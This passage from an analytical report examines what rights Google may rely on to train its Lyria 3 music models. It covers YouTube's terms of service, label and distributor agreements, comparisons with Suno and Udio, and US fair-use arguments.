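The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about disclosure. Google published the amount and general type of music used to train both versions of Magenta RealTime, the second three months after it launched Lyria 3 Pro. It could have done the same for Lyria 3 without naming any suppliers.

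### How far the papers reach Lyria 3

Google does not appear to have published a technical paper on Lyria 3, so other researchers may have only a blog post to cite. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a paper on music generation, cites a blog post for the model.

The closest substitute is *Live Music Models*, because it also covers Lyria RealTime, a more powerful relative of Magenta RealTime that Google runs on its own servers. The researchers say the two models share the same general design, but they do not state what Lyria RealTime was trained on or how large it is. *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a competing system, also notes that the size is not given.

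Google discloses that Lyria RealTime uses MuLan to interpret the user's prompts, whereas Magenta RealTime uses a newer model called MusicCoCa. This is the clearest published link between the 2022 research and a Lyria product. If Google kept the original MuLan, its training on the 44 million clips still influenced how Lyria RealTime interpreted prompts in 2025. But Google may have retrained MuLan on other music, and there is no public evidence that Lyria 3 uses it.

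*Encypher* (2026), a paper on a music system for dancers, says that Google trained Lyria RealTime on a much larger and more diverse dataset than Magenta RealTime, including studio recordings. It cites no source for this, and the claim does not appear in *Live Music Models*. The claim is plausible, because Magenta recommends Lyria RealTime to people who want a broader range of styles. The Lyria researchers used software to separate vocals from instruments in their recordings, so the dataset probably included singing.

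The most we can infer about Lyria 3's training data is that Google probably had hundreds of thousands of hours of music available when it started work on the Lyria models. Reusing a dataset is cheaper than building a new one, so it is plausible that Google trained Lyria 3 on some of the same recordings. But three years passed between MusicLM and Lyria 3, and Google may have replaced them to reduce its legal risk.

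The papers are even less useful to a musician who wants to know whether the datasets include a particular song, because none lists the tracks in its main dataset. Google's lawyers have called independent artists' claim that the company trained on their works an "unsupported hypothesis", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' lawsuit over Lyria 3 AI training*.

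The researchers did not mention permission, but that also proves little. They did not mention a licence for Magenta RealTime's stock music either, and Google probably had one. The size of the MuLan dataset is more informative, because Google could hardly have asked the owners of 50 million videos one by one. If it had permission to use that music, it must have got it mostly through standard terms that uploaders accept or contracts that cover whole catalogues.

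## YouTube's terms of service as a source of rights

In the rights statement, Google relies on permission from YouTube's terms of service and its partner agreements. Only the terms are public. They do not mention AI, but Google argues in court that they would allow it to train a music generator on the songs people upload. The independent musicians suing the company disagree, and they also dispute that they have admitted accepting the terms Google relies on.

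### What an uploader agrees to

The current US version of YouTube's *Terms of Service* is dated 15 December 2023. Under these terms, uploaders keep ownership of their videos and give YouTube a licence to use them.

The uploader grants the licence, even if somebody else owns the music in the video. Under the terms, uploaders also promise not to include other people's copyrighted material without permission or another legal right to use it.

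The licence goes to YouTube, which the US terms define as Google LLC, the company the musicians have sued. Google's lawyers instead say that the musicians licensed YouTube and its "Affiliates", and that Google is an affiliate. The terms define affiliates as the other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group. The lawyers' mistake does Google no harm, because the terms make Google itself the licence holder. If a separate Alphabet company trained Lyria, it would probably need YouTube to pass the permission on, which the terms allow.

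The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, so YouTube owes the uploader nothing for using the video. It is also non-exclusive, so the uploader can license the same song to others.

YouTube may "reproduce, distribute, prepare derivative works, display and perform" the video. Copying a song into a training dataset is reproduction, so the list covers the main act a developer needs permission for. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a remix. If a Lyria track came too close to an uploaded song, Google might argue that it had permission for that as well. The terms also define "including" as "including but not limited to", so the license does not have to name training to cover it.

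The terms limit YouTube's use of the video mainly by purpose, allowing use "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". The Service is the YouTube platform with its products and features. The terms do not define "business", and their only example of a permitted purpose is promoting and redistributing the Service. If "business" means everything Google sells, it includes Lyria.

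The licence ends a "commercially reasonable period of time" after a user deletes a video, but the terms do not specify how long that is. YouTube may also keep copies of the deleted video on its servers, as long as it does not display, distribute or perform them.

Deleting a song therefore does little about past training. The model would keep what it had learned, and nothing in the terms requires Google to retrain it without the song. Google's right to train a later model on the deleted song is more doubtful. The *Complaint* alleges that Google kept the copies it made for the first Lyria and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. If a musician deleted a song in early 2024 and Google used its stored copy to train Lyria 3 two years later, the licence would probably have ended by then, and permission to keep a copy is not obviously permission to train on it.

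### How the wording changed

Musicians joined YouTube at different times, so Google relies on several versions of the terms. *Declaration of Andrew H. Schapiro* (2026), a statement by one of Google's lawyers, lists the versions in force in January 2008, April 2012, December 2019, January 2022 and December 2023.

In July 2006, a YouTube blog post quoted the licence that users granted the company at the time (YouTube, 2006). It covered the business of YouTube and its successor but did not mention affiliates, and it ended as soon as the user removed the video. Google bought YouTube later that year. By January 2008, the licence also covered the business of affiliates. This addition is important for Google because selling a music generator is more clearly Google's business than YouTube's.

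| Version | Purpose of the licence | Does it include affiliates' business? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | The YouTube website and YouTube's business | No |
| January 2008 | The YouTube website and YouTube's business | Yes |
| April 2012 | The YouTube service and YouTube's business | Yes |
| December 2019 and December 2023, US | The YouTube service and YouTube's business | Yes, meaning the other Alphabet companies |
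| July 2019, Europe | Operating, promoting and improving the YouTube service | No |

The 2012 version is almost certainly the text of YouTube's *Terms of Service* dated 9 June 2010, which was still on the site in August 2017. It has a sentence that may help the musicians. Just before the main licence, the uploader licenses all copyright in the video to YouTube "for publication on the Service". A musician could argue that publication was the purpose of the whole agreement, and that the main licence only lists what YouTube needs to do to publish a video. Google could answer that the main licence extends to YouTube's business and would be pointless if it added nothing.

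The later US versions drop that sentence but keep its basic purpose. By April 2021, YouTube had named Google LLC as the service provider and defined its affiliates as the other Alphabet companies "now or in the future", a definition that includes companies Alphabet has yet to buy or create.

Google argues that it hardly matters which version of the terms applies, because the licence was always broad and users agreed to be bound by later changes. The 2010 terms support the second claim, since they treated anyone who kept using YouTube after an amendment as having accepted it. It is less clear whether later terms bind a musician who uploaded a song in 2011 and never used YouTube again. But the reference to affiliates' business goes back to 2008, so Google can base its main argument on the older versions too.

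The European terms are much less useful to Google than the US terms. Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2019) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the licence goes to Google Ireland Limited "for the purpose of operating, promoting, and improving the Service" and does not cover the general business of YouTube or its affiliates. Google could say that training Lyria improves YouTube, because Dream Track uses the model to make soundtracks for YouTube videos. That argument is harder to make for Lyria's use in the Gemini app or Google Cloud.

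YouTube told European users in 2019 that it had clarified the licence, was not asking for additional permissions and had made "no difference in how we're using your content". The musicians could use this to argue that YouTube understood the earlier, broader wording to cover little more than running the platform. This is weak evidence, because a company that narrows a licence has no need to ask for more permission, and YouTube was describing its practice at the time, not everything the older terms allowed.

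### Google's argument in court

Google set out its licence defence on 8 June 2026 in a memorandum supporting its motion to dismiss, a request to end the lawsuit at the start. The court assumes that the alleged facts are true when deciding such a motion, so Google can argue that the licence would cover training without saying whether it trained on these musicians' songs. Google (2026) says that the musicians' only basis for claiming it trained on their songs is that the songs were on YouTube.

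The musicians made their songs available on YouTube, and Google argues in its defence that they accepted the terms of service by doing so. The terms let Google reproduce the songs and prepare derivative works in connection with its business. A copyright owner who has licensed a use cannot sue the licensee for that use, so Google says the claims fail.

At this stage, the court would normally look only at the complaint. Google argues that the court may also read YouTube's terms, because the musicians refer to them repeatedly and should not be able to avoid dismissal by leaving the document out. This is an established rule, but it only lets the court consider the text of the terms. It does not resolve whether a particular musician accepted them, or for which songs.

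Google cites two earlier rulings to show that courts dismiss similar claims because of YouTube's terms. In *Business Casual v. YouTube* (2022), by Google's account, a federal court in New York dismissed copyright claims on the basis of the same licence wording. The court also reaffirmed that owners may not sue their licensees for infringement. That principle protects only licensees who stay within the licence, so it does not settle whether this licence covers training.

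Google gives even less detail about *Enhanced Athlete v. Google* (2020), a California case, saying only that the court dismissed a claim based on YouTube's terms. Those terms contain many clauses besides the licence. Both rulings came before Google published MusicLM in January 2023, and Google does not suggest that either court considered AI training. The rulings help Google show that courts take the terms seriously, but they do little to establish what the licence covers.

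The musicians also accuse Google of extracting "voiceprints", measurements that identify a person by voice. An Illinois law forbids this without a specific written release. Google concedes in a footnote that the licence does not cover this claim, although it argues that the claim fails for other reasons. So even on Google's reading, uploading a song is not consent to everything a company might do with the recording.

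### The dispute over "business"

The musicians answered in late June. According to a summary of their brief by the legal news service MLex, *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), they argue that the terms permit use "in connection with the service", and that this does not include using whole music catalogues to train and sell a competing generator. Google replied in July that the musicians were trying to narrow the licence artificially, against its plain terms, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026).

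Each side emphasises the half of the phrase that suits it. The musicians, in MLex's summary, rely on the words about the Service. Google's memorandum describes a licence to use the songs "in connection with Google's business", leaving out the Service, and quotes the 2008 and 2012 versions with an ellipsis at that point. The full wording joins the two halves with "and", which could mean that a use must be connected with both or that either is enough.

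Google has the better argument on the literal wording. The sentence most naturally lists two areas in which YouTube may use a video. If every use had to serve the YouTube platform, there would be little reason to mention the business of other Alphabet companies. Google also sells access to Lyria, so training it is part of Google's business in the ordinary sense.

Other parts of the agreement give the musicians' case some support. A separate clause in the current terms lets YouTube make money from videos "on the Service", for example by showing advertisements. That clause would be largely unnecessary if the main licence already allowed Google to make money from them anywhere. The terms also include a warning that automated systems may analyse uploaded videos, but the stated purpose is to detect infringement and abuse. A musician who read that warning would have no particular reason to expect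 Google to train a music generator on the videos as well.

These clues are not conclusive, because contracts often contain overlapping clauses and the examples in YouTube's terms are expressly illustrative. A stronger objection to Google's reading is how much it would allow. If the terms cover any use in an affiliate's business, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, could put an unsigned singer's song in a television advertisement without asking or paying. Advertisers normally pay for that right, and few musicians would think they had given it away by posting a video. A court that found this result implausible would have to limit the phrase somehow, and the obvious limit is to require a connection with YouTube.

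Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game*, an article from the music trade press, accuses Google of obtaining valuable rights through terms that it knows "grassroots artists will never read". That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but people who accept a contract are usually bound by it even if they did not read it.

The better legal argument is that someone who read the terms in 2008 or 2012 would have taken them to be about hosting and promoting videos, since commercial music generators of this kind did not exist. Google can answer that a broad licence may cover later technology, and that YouTube chose general words to avoid needing a new contract for every new product.

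*Clause 24*, a guide to the older wording from the Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School, interprets the licence fairly broadly, as letting YouTube copy, change and distribute an upload, and let others do the same, without specific approval or payment. It rates the clause as neither the best nor the worst of its kind. Its interpretation supports Google on which acts the licence allows, but the short explanation does not discuss the purpose of the use, which is the main difficulty with AI training.

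California law governs the terms. Courts there, as elsewhere in the United States, can interpret an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it. They also generally do not dismiss a case based on a contract with two reasonable readings, since the parties may have evidence about what it meant. To have the case dismissed on this basis, Google therefore has to persuade the court that the wording clearly covers training, and the musicians do not yet need to prove that their reading is correct.

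### Who accepted the terms

Even if the licence covers training, Google must show that it came from people entitled to grant it. MLex's summary of the musicians' brief is awkwardly worded here, but the musicians appear to argue that they have not admitted uploading the songs personally, accepting the versions of the terms that Google selected, or having authority to act for every owner. They also deny that a statement from Google's own lawyer can settle these matters.

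Google's memorandum says that the musicians uploaded the audio files "directly". Its July reply, as MLex summarises it, says that they chose to "distribute and market" their songs on YouTube. The difference matters because a musician can distribute a song on YouTube without uploading it. Suppose Maya, an independent singer, writes and records a song by herself and owns both the composition and the recording. Her song could reach YouTube in several ways.

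If Maya uploads the song to her own channel, she accepts the standard terms and has the right to license both copyrights. This is the best case for Google, because the only real question is whether AI training is a purpose the terms permit.

The answer may change if other people own part of the song. If Maya had written it with Tom, either of them could usually grant a non-exclusive license to the composition under US law, but would have to share any income with the other. If they had transferred the composition to a publisher, Maya could license only the recording.

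**A distributor delivers it.** Maya might instead pay a distributor to send the song to YouTube, Spotify and other services. Directrix, a Chicago band whose members are among the plaintiffs, releases its music through the distributor EmuBands. Maya's distributor would provide the recording to YouTube, probably under a negotiated contract instead of the standard terms. Whether Google may train on the recording would then depend on that contract and on the rights Maya gave the distributor.

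Maya may well have accepted YouTube's terms anyway, for instance when she opened a channel to post rehearsal videos. That does not automatically license the song the distributor delivered, because under the current terms users grant a licence to use "that Content", meaning the content they provided. Google would have to show that the distributor was acting for Maya when it delivered the song and that the distributor accepted the same terms. Otherwise, Google would have to rely on the distributor's own agreement.

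The same uncertainty applies to Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted music in uploads by comparing them with reference files from rights holders. In the *Complaint*, the musicians say there are more than 50 million of these files, including full recordings and ownership information. They allege, without direct evidence, that Google used the system as a source of training data. The files would be convenient for training because they are complete and well labelled. But rights holders send them so that YouTube can find copies of their songs, and the contracts covering them may not include the standard upload licence.

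Suppose a fan copies the song from Maya's website and posts it on YouTube. The fan accepts the terms but cannot license the music to Google, however broad the licence's wording, because the fan does not own it.

The fan breaks YouTube's terms by uploading other people's material, and agrees under those terms to cover Google's losses from any resulting claim. The terms do not take away Maya's right to sue. Google would not escape liability just by showing that it believed the fan, because copyright infringement does not require intent. The fan's promise of compensation is also worth very little in practice, because the fan is anonymous.

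Maya may have uploaded the same recording herself, in which case Google could argue that the licence she granted covers the song whichever copy it used. That argument would not work if she had never posted the recording, or if the fan had filmed a different performance at a concert.

These cases would be hard to separate in a large collection of videos. Google's researchers described no check on who owned the music in the videos they collected for MuLan. If Google built Lyria 3's training data in a similar way and relied on the YouTube licence, some of the licences would probably be worthless. Google could reduce that problem by using only official channels or comparing videos with Content ID records, but it has not said whether it did either.

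### YouTube's setting for other AI companies

In December 2024, YouTube added a setting to YouTube Studio, its tool for managing channels, that lets creators allow other companies to train AI models on their videos. The setting is off by default.

The setting does not limit Google's own training. The licence in YouTube's terms does not depend on it, and TheWrap has reported that creators cannot opt out of Google's use of their videos. The terms also forbid users from downloading videos or collecting them with automated tools without permission, but this restriction does not apply to YouTube itself.

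The musicians could still use the setting to support their reading of the licence. YouTube can sublicense uploads in connection with its business. If that business includes AI training, YouTube could arguably allow other companies to train on the videos without asking anyone. Its decision to ask creators suggests that it sees training as different from ordinary hosting and promotion. But YouTube may have asked for permission it did not legally need, simply to avoid angering creators.

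A musician who leaves the setting off withholds permission from other AI companies, but Google can still rely on the upload licence. Under the terms, the musician can end that licence only by removing the song from YouTube, which also means losing the audience and income it brings there.

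## Agreements with labels, publishers and distributors

Google cites partner agreements as one source of its right to use the training data, but has not named any. YouTube certainly has contracts with the large music companies, which it needs to run its streaming service, YouTube Music. The contracts are confidential, so it is unclear whether any lets Google train a music generator. Outsiders have to rely on company announcements, earnings calls and press reports, which often cite unnamed sources.

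### What an ordinary contract covers

The three largest music companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, are known as the majors. Each has record labels and a publishing business. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told investors on 30 October 2025 that the company's current YouTube contract covered recordings and publishing across "all aspects of YouTube's various music services and platforms", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes ‘guardrails’ around AI*.

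A music company's contract with YouTube typically lets YouTube play its music to the public in return for a share of advertising and subscription income. A label with such a contract earns a little money each time someone plays one of its songs. Copying a song into a training dataset isn't a play, so a formula based on plays pays the label nothing for it. A label that meant to allow training would probably have asked for a separate clause and a separate price. But some contracts may give YouTube a general right to use recordings to develop its products, and Google could argue that this covers Lyria.

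YouTube has made separate arrangements for new uses of music before. In 2022 it worked with rights holders on Creator Music, a library of tracks that creators can license for their videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube trained its AI using pop songs* (2024). Adding a song to a video resembles streaming much more than AI training does.

Rights holders send YouTube reference files of their recordings for Content ID, which has a narrower purpose than streaming. In *An artist-centric approach to AI innovation*, Grainge describes Content ID as a royalty system that let users add copyrighted music to their videos.

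Matching and training both require a computer to analyse whole recordings. Matching lets a label control copies of its music and earn from them, so the label has good reason to supply its catalogue for that purpose. But training can give Google a product that competes with the label's music, and the label has no obvious reason to allow that for free.

Whether Google had permission to train on the reference files would still depend on the wording of the contract. Training would go beyond a permission to use the files only to find matches, but Google would have a better argument if YouTube may also use them to "improve its services", for example. The independent musicians have not shown which wording applies, or that Google used reference files for Lyria.

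### The first AI partnerships

In August 2023 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, set out three principles in *Our principles for partnering with the music industry on AI technology*. He promised "appropriate protections" and new opportunities for music partners "who decide to participate". The principles do not mention training data.

YouTube also launched its Music AI Incubator, a programme in which Universal's artists, songwriters and producers would give feedback on experimental tools. The first participants included the singer Anitta, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and the estate of Frank Sinatra. Grainge wrote that artists should keep "their power to choose" and receive fair pay. Neither he nor Mohan wrote that Universal had licensed its recordings for training.

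That month, Fortune (2023) cited a Financial Times report that Universal and Google were discussing a tool for making new tracks with artists' voices or lyrics. Copyright holders would be paid, and only artists who opted in would take part. The same article described Google's submission to an Australian government consultation, arguing that AI developers should be free to train on copyrighted content under a new fair use exception.

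These positions are compatible. Google may be willing to pay for a recognisable voice while believing it owes nothing for training on the recordings. If so, we can infer little about the rest of the training data from an agreement about an artist's voice.

Dream Track, which Google announced with the first Lyria in November 2023, was an agreement on the use of artists' voices. YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI* names nine artists who chose to take part, including Charlie Puth, Sia and John Legend. A YouTube creator picked one of them and typed an idea, and Lyria produced up to 30 seconds of music with an AI version of that artist's voice. Universal and Warner were partners in the pilot, according to Complete Music Update.

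The labels had some control over the results. In an open letter (YouTube, 2023), YouTube's head of music, Lyor Cohen, wrote that labels and distributors representing the participants could request removals. He also wrote that YouTube and the industry still had to develop systems for payment and attribution.

The consent of nine artists can't cover all of the music the first Lyria was trained on. Google presented Lyria as a general model for vocals and instrumentals in Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023). Google had trained an earlier model, MusicLM, on 280,000 hours of audio, and the complete works of nine singers would be a tiny fraction of that. Google named the singers in its announcement but did not describe the training data.

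The Dream Track agreements may be irrelevant to Lyria 3. Music Business Worldwide noted in February 2026 that Lyria 3 makes original vocals, whereas the first version of Dream Track imitated the participants' voices.

### Reports that Google trained first and asked later

In January 2024 Billboard reported that Google had trained a music model on a large set of recordings, including some from the major labels. Google "then went to show it to rights holders, rather than asking permission first", according to Billboard's summary, which RightsTech reproduces in *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024). According to the *Complaint*, Billboard had four independent sources with direct knowledge of the label negotiations.

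Tubefilter adds that YouTube did get "one-off licenses" before it launched Dream Track. The objection was that by the time the labels saw what Lyria could do, they could no longer keep their recordings out of its training.

A YouTube spokesperson told Billboard that the company remained committed to working with its music partners to "develop AI responsibly" and to reward those who took part. In the statement, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Google trained on the recordings.

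Billboard's report is fairly strong evidence, because it had several sources and YouTube did not dispute the central claim in that reply. But the sources were anonymous, and people close to a negotiation may want to strengthen one side's position. The report also describes a model at least two years older than Lyria 3. Google could have licensed the same recordings in the meantime, replaced them, or kept using them without a licence.

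By June 2024 YouTube was trying to license music for new AI tools. The Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that YouTube wanted to offer the major labels lump sums for the music of particular artists, with the artists' permission. YouTube hoped to sign up dozens of artists, after only ten had agreed to take part in Dream Track. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube in talks with Sony, Universal, Warner to license music* summarises the report.

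In a reply quoted by the news site OODA Loop, YouTube said it did not plan to expand Dream Track but was talking to labels about other experiments. This confirms the talks, but not their terms or whether they led to a contract.

An executive at a large music company told the Financial Times that "technically the companies have the copyrights" but that they needed to think about how to proceed. A label that owns a recording can often license it without asking the singer. So even if Google has a training licence from a label, the artists on that label may not have agreed to it.

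Of the major labels, Sony opposed AI training most openly. In May 2024 it wrote to about 700 AI developers, including Google, to say that it was opting out of AI training by default. The letter could not cancel any permission Sony had already given in a contract, but it suggests that Sony did not regard its ordinary YouTube contract as permission to train.

In November 2024 Business Insider published an article about Orca, a music tool. According to the headline, Google DeepMind and YouTube built the "mind-blowing" tool but shelved it after it "hit a copyright snag". The musicians cite the article in the *Complaint* and allege that Google shelved Orca because of copyright and legal concerns. They make the claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand, and they include no reply from Google to it.

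If the account is right, Google stopped a product because of the copyright risk. The account does not explain why Google went ahead with Lyria 3. Google may have obtained licences, used different music, or decided to accept more risk.

### Whether any known agreement covers Lyria

Universal's October 2025 contract is recent and deals with AI, so it could include a training licence. Music Business Worldwide reports that Grainge told investors it contained "really important guardrails" for artists and writers on AI content. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, spoke of "key protections".

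Both descriptions sound more like limits on YouTube than a licence for Google. Those limits may cover AI songs that users upload rather than training, since Grainge referred to AI "content" and Nash to the interests of artists on YouTube's platform.

Universal discussed two other AI deals on the same call, with Udio and Stability AI, and said that such partnerships could bring artists and songwriters new income. If Universal had also licensed its catalogue for Lyria, it would have had good reason to tell investors, although the contract might have required secrecy. Google released Lyria 3 less than four months after that call, so it may have collected much of the training data under an earlier contract.

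Universal has said elsewhere that it was the first company to make "AI-related agreements" with platforms such as YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. The phrase is broad and could refer to the incubator and Dream Track.

Sony, Warner and the large publishers do not appear to have announced any agreement that covers the training of Lyria. Nor does Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for many independent labels. Any of them may have signed confidential contracts.

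YouTube's latest measures for musicians also leave the question open. When it announced its tool for detecting imitated singing voices on 4 December 2026, it published a comment from Nash, who praised the tool and the new limits on payouts for AI tracks but did not mention training. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists cannot yet earn money from the imitations the tool finds. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told her that control had to come first and "may lead to future opportunities". Cohen had written about the need for new payment systems three years earlier.

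One published agreement names Lyria 3 Pro. In May 2026 Google announced a partnership with Believe, a French music company that owns the distributor TuneCore. Forsgren (2026) explains in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that Believe would offer its artists Flow Music, the songwriting tool that runs on Lyria 3 Pro, and that a selected group would meet Google's product team every week to give feedback. The announcement does not mention Believe licensing its artists' music for training.

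Forsgren repeated the rights statement but applied it to Lyria 3 Pro by name, which removes most of the doubt about whether Google meant the March sentence to cover that model too. Forsgren did not name the partners.

TuneCore's rules for AI music suggest that it considers Lyria licensed. It accepts AI-generated songs only if the model was trained on "fully licensed datasets", and it lists Flow Music as an approved partner. Google has not claimed as much in its own announcements, because it also relies on applicable law.

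Google may have given Believe private assurances, TuneCore may count the YouTube licence as a licence, or TuneCore may have applied its rule loosely to a business partner. TuneCore advises artists to look for clear information about a tool's training data and to be cautious if they can't find it. An artist who read only Google's public statements about Lyria would have reason to be cautious on that advice.

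Music Business Worldwide's *Believe partners with Google to offer AI music creation tool Flow Music* reports that Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said a week before the Google announcement that the company was automatically blocking songs from unlicensed "pirate studios". Approving an unlicensed generator days later would have embarrassed Believe, so it is more likely that Believe asked Google about its training data. Believe has not published an answer.

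### What Suno and Udio have disclosed

Google's two best-known competitors have named companies that license music to them. Both had a strong incentive to do so, because the major labels sued them in 2024 and the agreements helped settle some of the claims.

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026. Its partners include Warner, the music company BMG and Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from that used for its older models, which it was retiring the same day. He added that the new data included nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno.

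Brody described the training data as licensed music and user data. Suno explained that the user data consists of preferences. Suno makes two versions of each song and records signs of which one the user likes better. Without that explanation, people might have assumed Suno was training on audio its users had uploaded.

Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote that the company's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, as quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). According to Music Business Worldwide, Kyncl has also said that in any AI deal, partners must commit to licensed models and pay properly, and artists must be able to choose whether new AI recordings use their name, image, likeness or voice.

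Under that last condition, a Warner singer could refuse to let Suno's users imitate her voice, but Kyncl did not promise in his statement that she could also refuse to let Suno train on her recordings.

Believe (2026) announced that Suno would train its new models on music from "participating" artists and labels, and that artists who consented would be paid. Artists can separately opt in to new products the two companies develop. Believe's announcement with Google four months earlier contained no such terms. Believe's artists got access to a tool, and some got a chance to advise on it. If they had also been licensing their songs to Google, Believe would probably have advertised the payment, as it did with Suno.

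Udio is more closely connected to Lyria because four researchers whom Google credited on the first Lyria left to found it, as the musicians suing Google point out in the *Complaint*. When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it agreed to turn its service into a new platform. Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call* reports that Grainge said the company would train the platform on "authorized and licensed music", and that artists will be able to opt in.

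Universal licensed both recordings and publishing to Udio, according to the law firm Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. But Universal cannot license a composition that belongs entirely to another publisher, so Udio still needs other agreements. The blog AI Musicpreneur lists Merlin and the publisher Kobalt among Udio's other licensors, and Kyncl has named Udio as a partner of Warner.

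Under the Universal agreement, Udio's users must also keep their songs on its app and cannot upload them to streaming services, which angered many subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). The restriction keeps those songs from competing with Universal's artists on services such as Spotify. TuneCore, by contrast, promotes Flow Music as a way to make songs that are ready to distribute.

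| Generator | Named licensors | Artists' choice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | Warner, BMG and Believe | Believe's artists decide whether to take part; Warner requires an opt-in for names, likenesses and voices | Warner's artists and songwriters share in subscription revenue; Believe promises payment but gives no rate |
| Udio | Universal and Warner; reportedly also Merlin and Kobalt | Reported opt-in for artists | Universal expects new income for artists and songwriters but gives no formula |
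| Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Universal Music Group (2026) announced another agreement of this kind in September, with the audio company ElevenLabs, for a platform where fans can remix songs by "participating artists". A remix service needs permission to use particular songs in its product, but that permission does not necessarily cover training a general music generator. Brody similarly said it was wrong to see Suno's partnerships mainly as a way of "acquiring the data to train our models". Google's partner agreements may also be mostly about products.

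### What a fuller disclosure would contain

Google could publish as much as Suno has without revealing its prices. It could name the companies that licensed music for training and say whether each licensed recordings, compositions or both. It could also explain whether artists had a choice or their labels decided for them, and whether Google pays a lump sum or a share of Lyria's revenue.

A list of the catalogues Google left out would be equally useful. Thousands of musicians can tell from Brody's remark about Universal and Sony that Suno did not license their recordings for v6. If Google said the same about Sony, for example, a Sony artist would no longer have to guess from a letter sent in 2024.

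However, names alone could mislead readers unless Google also gave the share of the training data that each source of rights covers. Suno has not given these shares either.

Google could also disclose whether it started again with new data, as Suno says it did for v6. The musicians allege that Google reused its old copies for Lyria 3. Unless Google discloses this, outsiders cannot tell whether the recordings in Billboard's 2024 report are still in the training data.

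## Copyright law as a source of rights

Some songs on YouTube are covered by neither the upload licence nor Google's contracts, such as a recording that a fan posted without the musician's permission. If Google trained Lyria 3 on such songs, it would have to rely on "applicable law", the last source of rights named in its statement. In the United States this mainly means fair use, and in the European Union the text and data mining exception.

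No US court appears to have decided whether training a music generator is fair use. A German court has applied the American fair use rule to Suno and ruled against the company. American judges have so far ruled on models trained on books and on legal summaries, with mixed results.

### Fair use and a music generator

Fair use is a defence, so the company that copied the work has to prove it.

The first fair-use factor, the purpose of the copying, favours a "transformative" use, one that adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a new style is not enough. Warhol had turned a photograph of the singer Prince into a portrait, but his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine for a story about Prince, which is a normal use for such a photograph.

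Google uses the patterns it finds in songs to make more music for people to enjoy. This weakens an argument it could make, that it copies songs to find patterns in them whereas listeners play them for enjoyment. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office said that training on large and varied datasets will often be transformative, but that training an audio model on recordings to generate new recordings is at best modestly so. It would consider a model that removes distortion from recordings more transformative.

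The second factor, the nature of the copied work, favours musicians because music is creative, but judges rarely give it much weight.

The third is how much of the work the company copied. Lyria 3 Pro has to follow a verse with a chorus, so Google probably trained it on long passages or whole songs. The Munich court found that Suno needed complete recordings because a model cannot learn from fragments how a piece develops over several minutes, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

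Copying whole works does not rule out fair use. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of entire books for a search tool, partly because users saw only short extracts. The Copyright Office similarly thinks such copying counts less against a developer whose model has effective limits on reproducing protected works. Google's output filters could therefore help its case for fair use.

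### Harm to the market for music

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the copied work. It is often the most important, and judges disagree about which kinds of harm count.

The clearest harm comes from output that replaces a particular song. If Lyria produced a near-copy of a musician's track, a film-maker could use the copy without paying the musician. Google points out that the musicians suing it have not identified any such copy.

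Maya could also lose licence fees if developers normally pay to train on music and one copies hers for free. AI companies call this argument circular, since she can charge for training only if the law requires permission, which is what the court has to decide. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta book cases both agreed with the companies. The Copyright Office would count lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

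Musicians have better evidence of such a market than the book authors had. Suno and Udio now license music from large companies, and in July 2026 the German collecting society GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files for AI developers, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). Google could answer that few licences were available when it collected its data, because most of these deals date from late 2025 or after. Reports that YouTube was offering labels money for AI licences in 2024 would weaken that answer.

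The most disputed harm is market dilution, in which large numbers of new works reduce demand for older ones. Suppose Maya sells calm piano tracks to podcasters for $30 each. If a podcaster uses Lyria to generate a calm piano track that copies nothing of Maya's, she loses at most one sale, but if most podcasters do the same, she loses her income. The example is realistic because Google suggested using Lyria 3 Pro for podcasts.

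The usual objection to the dilution argument is that copyright has never protected musicians from competition. A student may learn from Maya's records and then undercut her prices. Its supporters reply that a student needs years to learn and then writes a few tracks a month, while a model can supply every podcaster at once. The Copyright Office accepted dilution as a form of harm but acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

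Even if a court accepts the argument, Maya has to connect her losses to the copying. A generator trained only on licensed music might have taken the same customers. Google has built one, Magenta RealTime, from stock music, so it could argue that podcasters would have stopped paying Maya anyway. She would need evidence that access to unlicensed recordings made Lyria a much stronger competitor.

### Soundalikes

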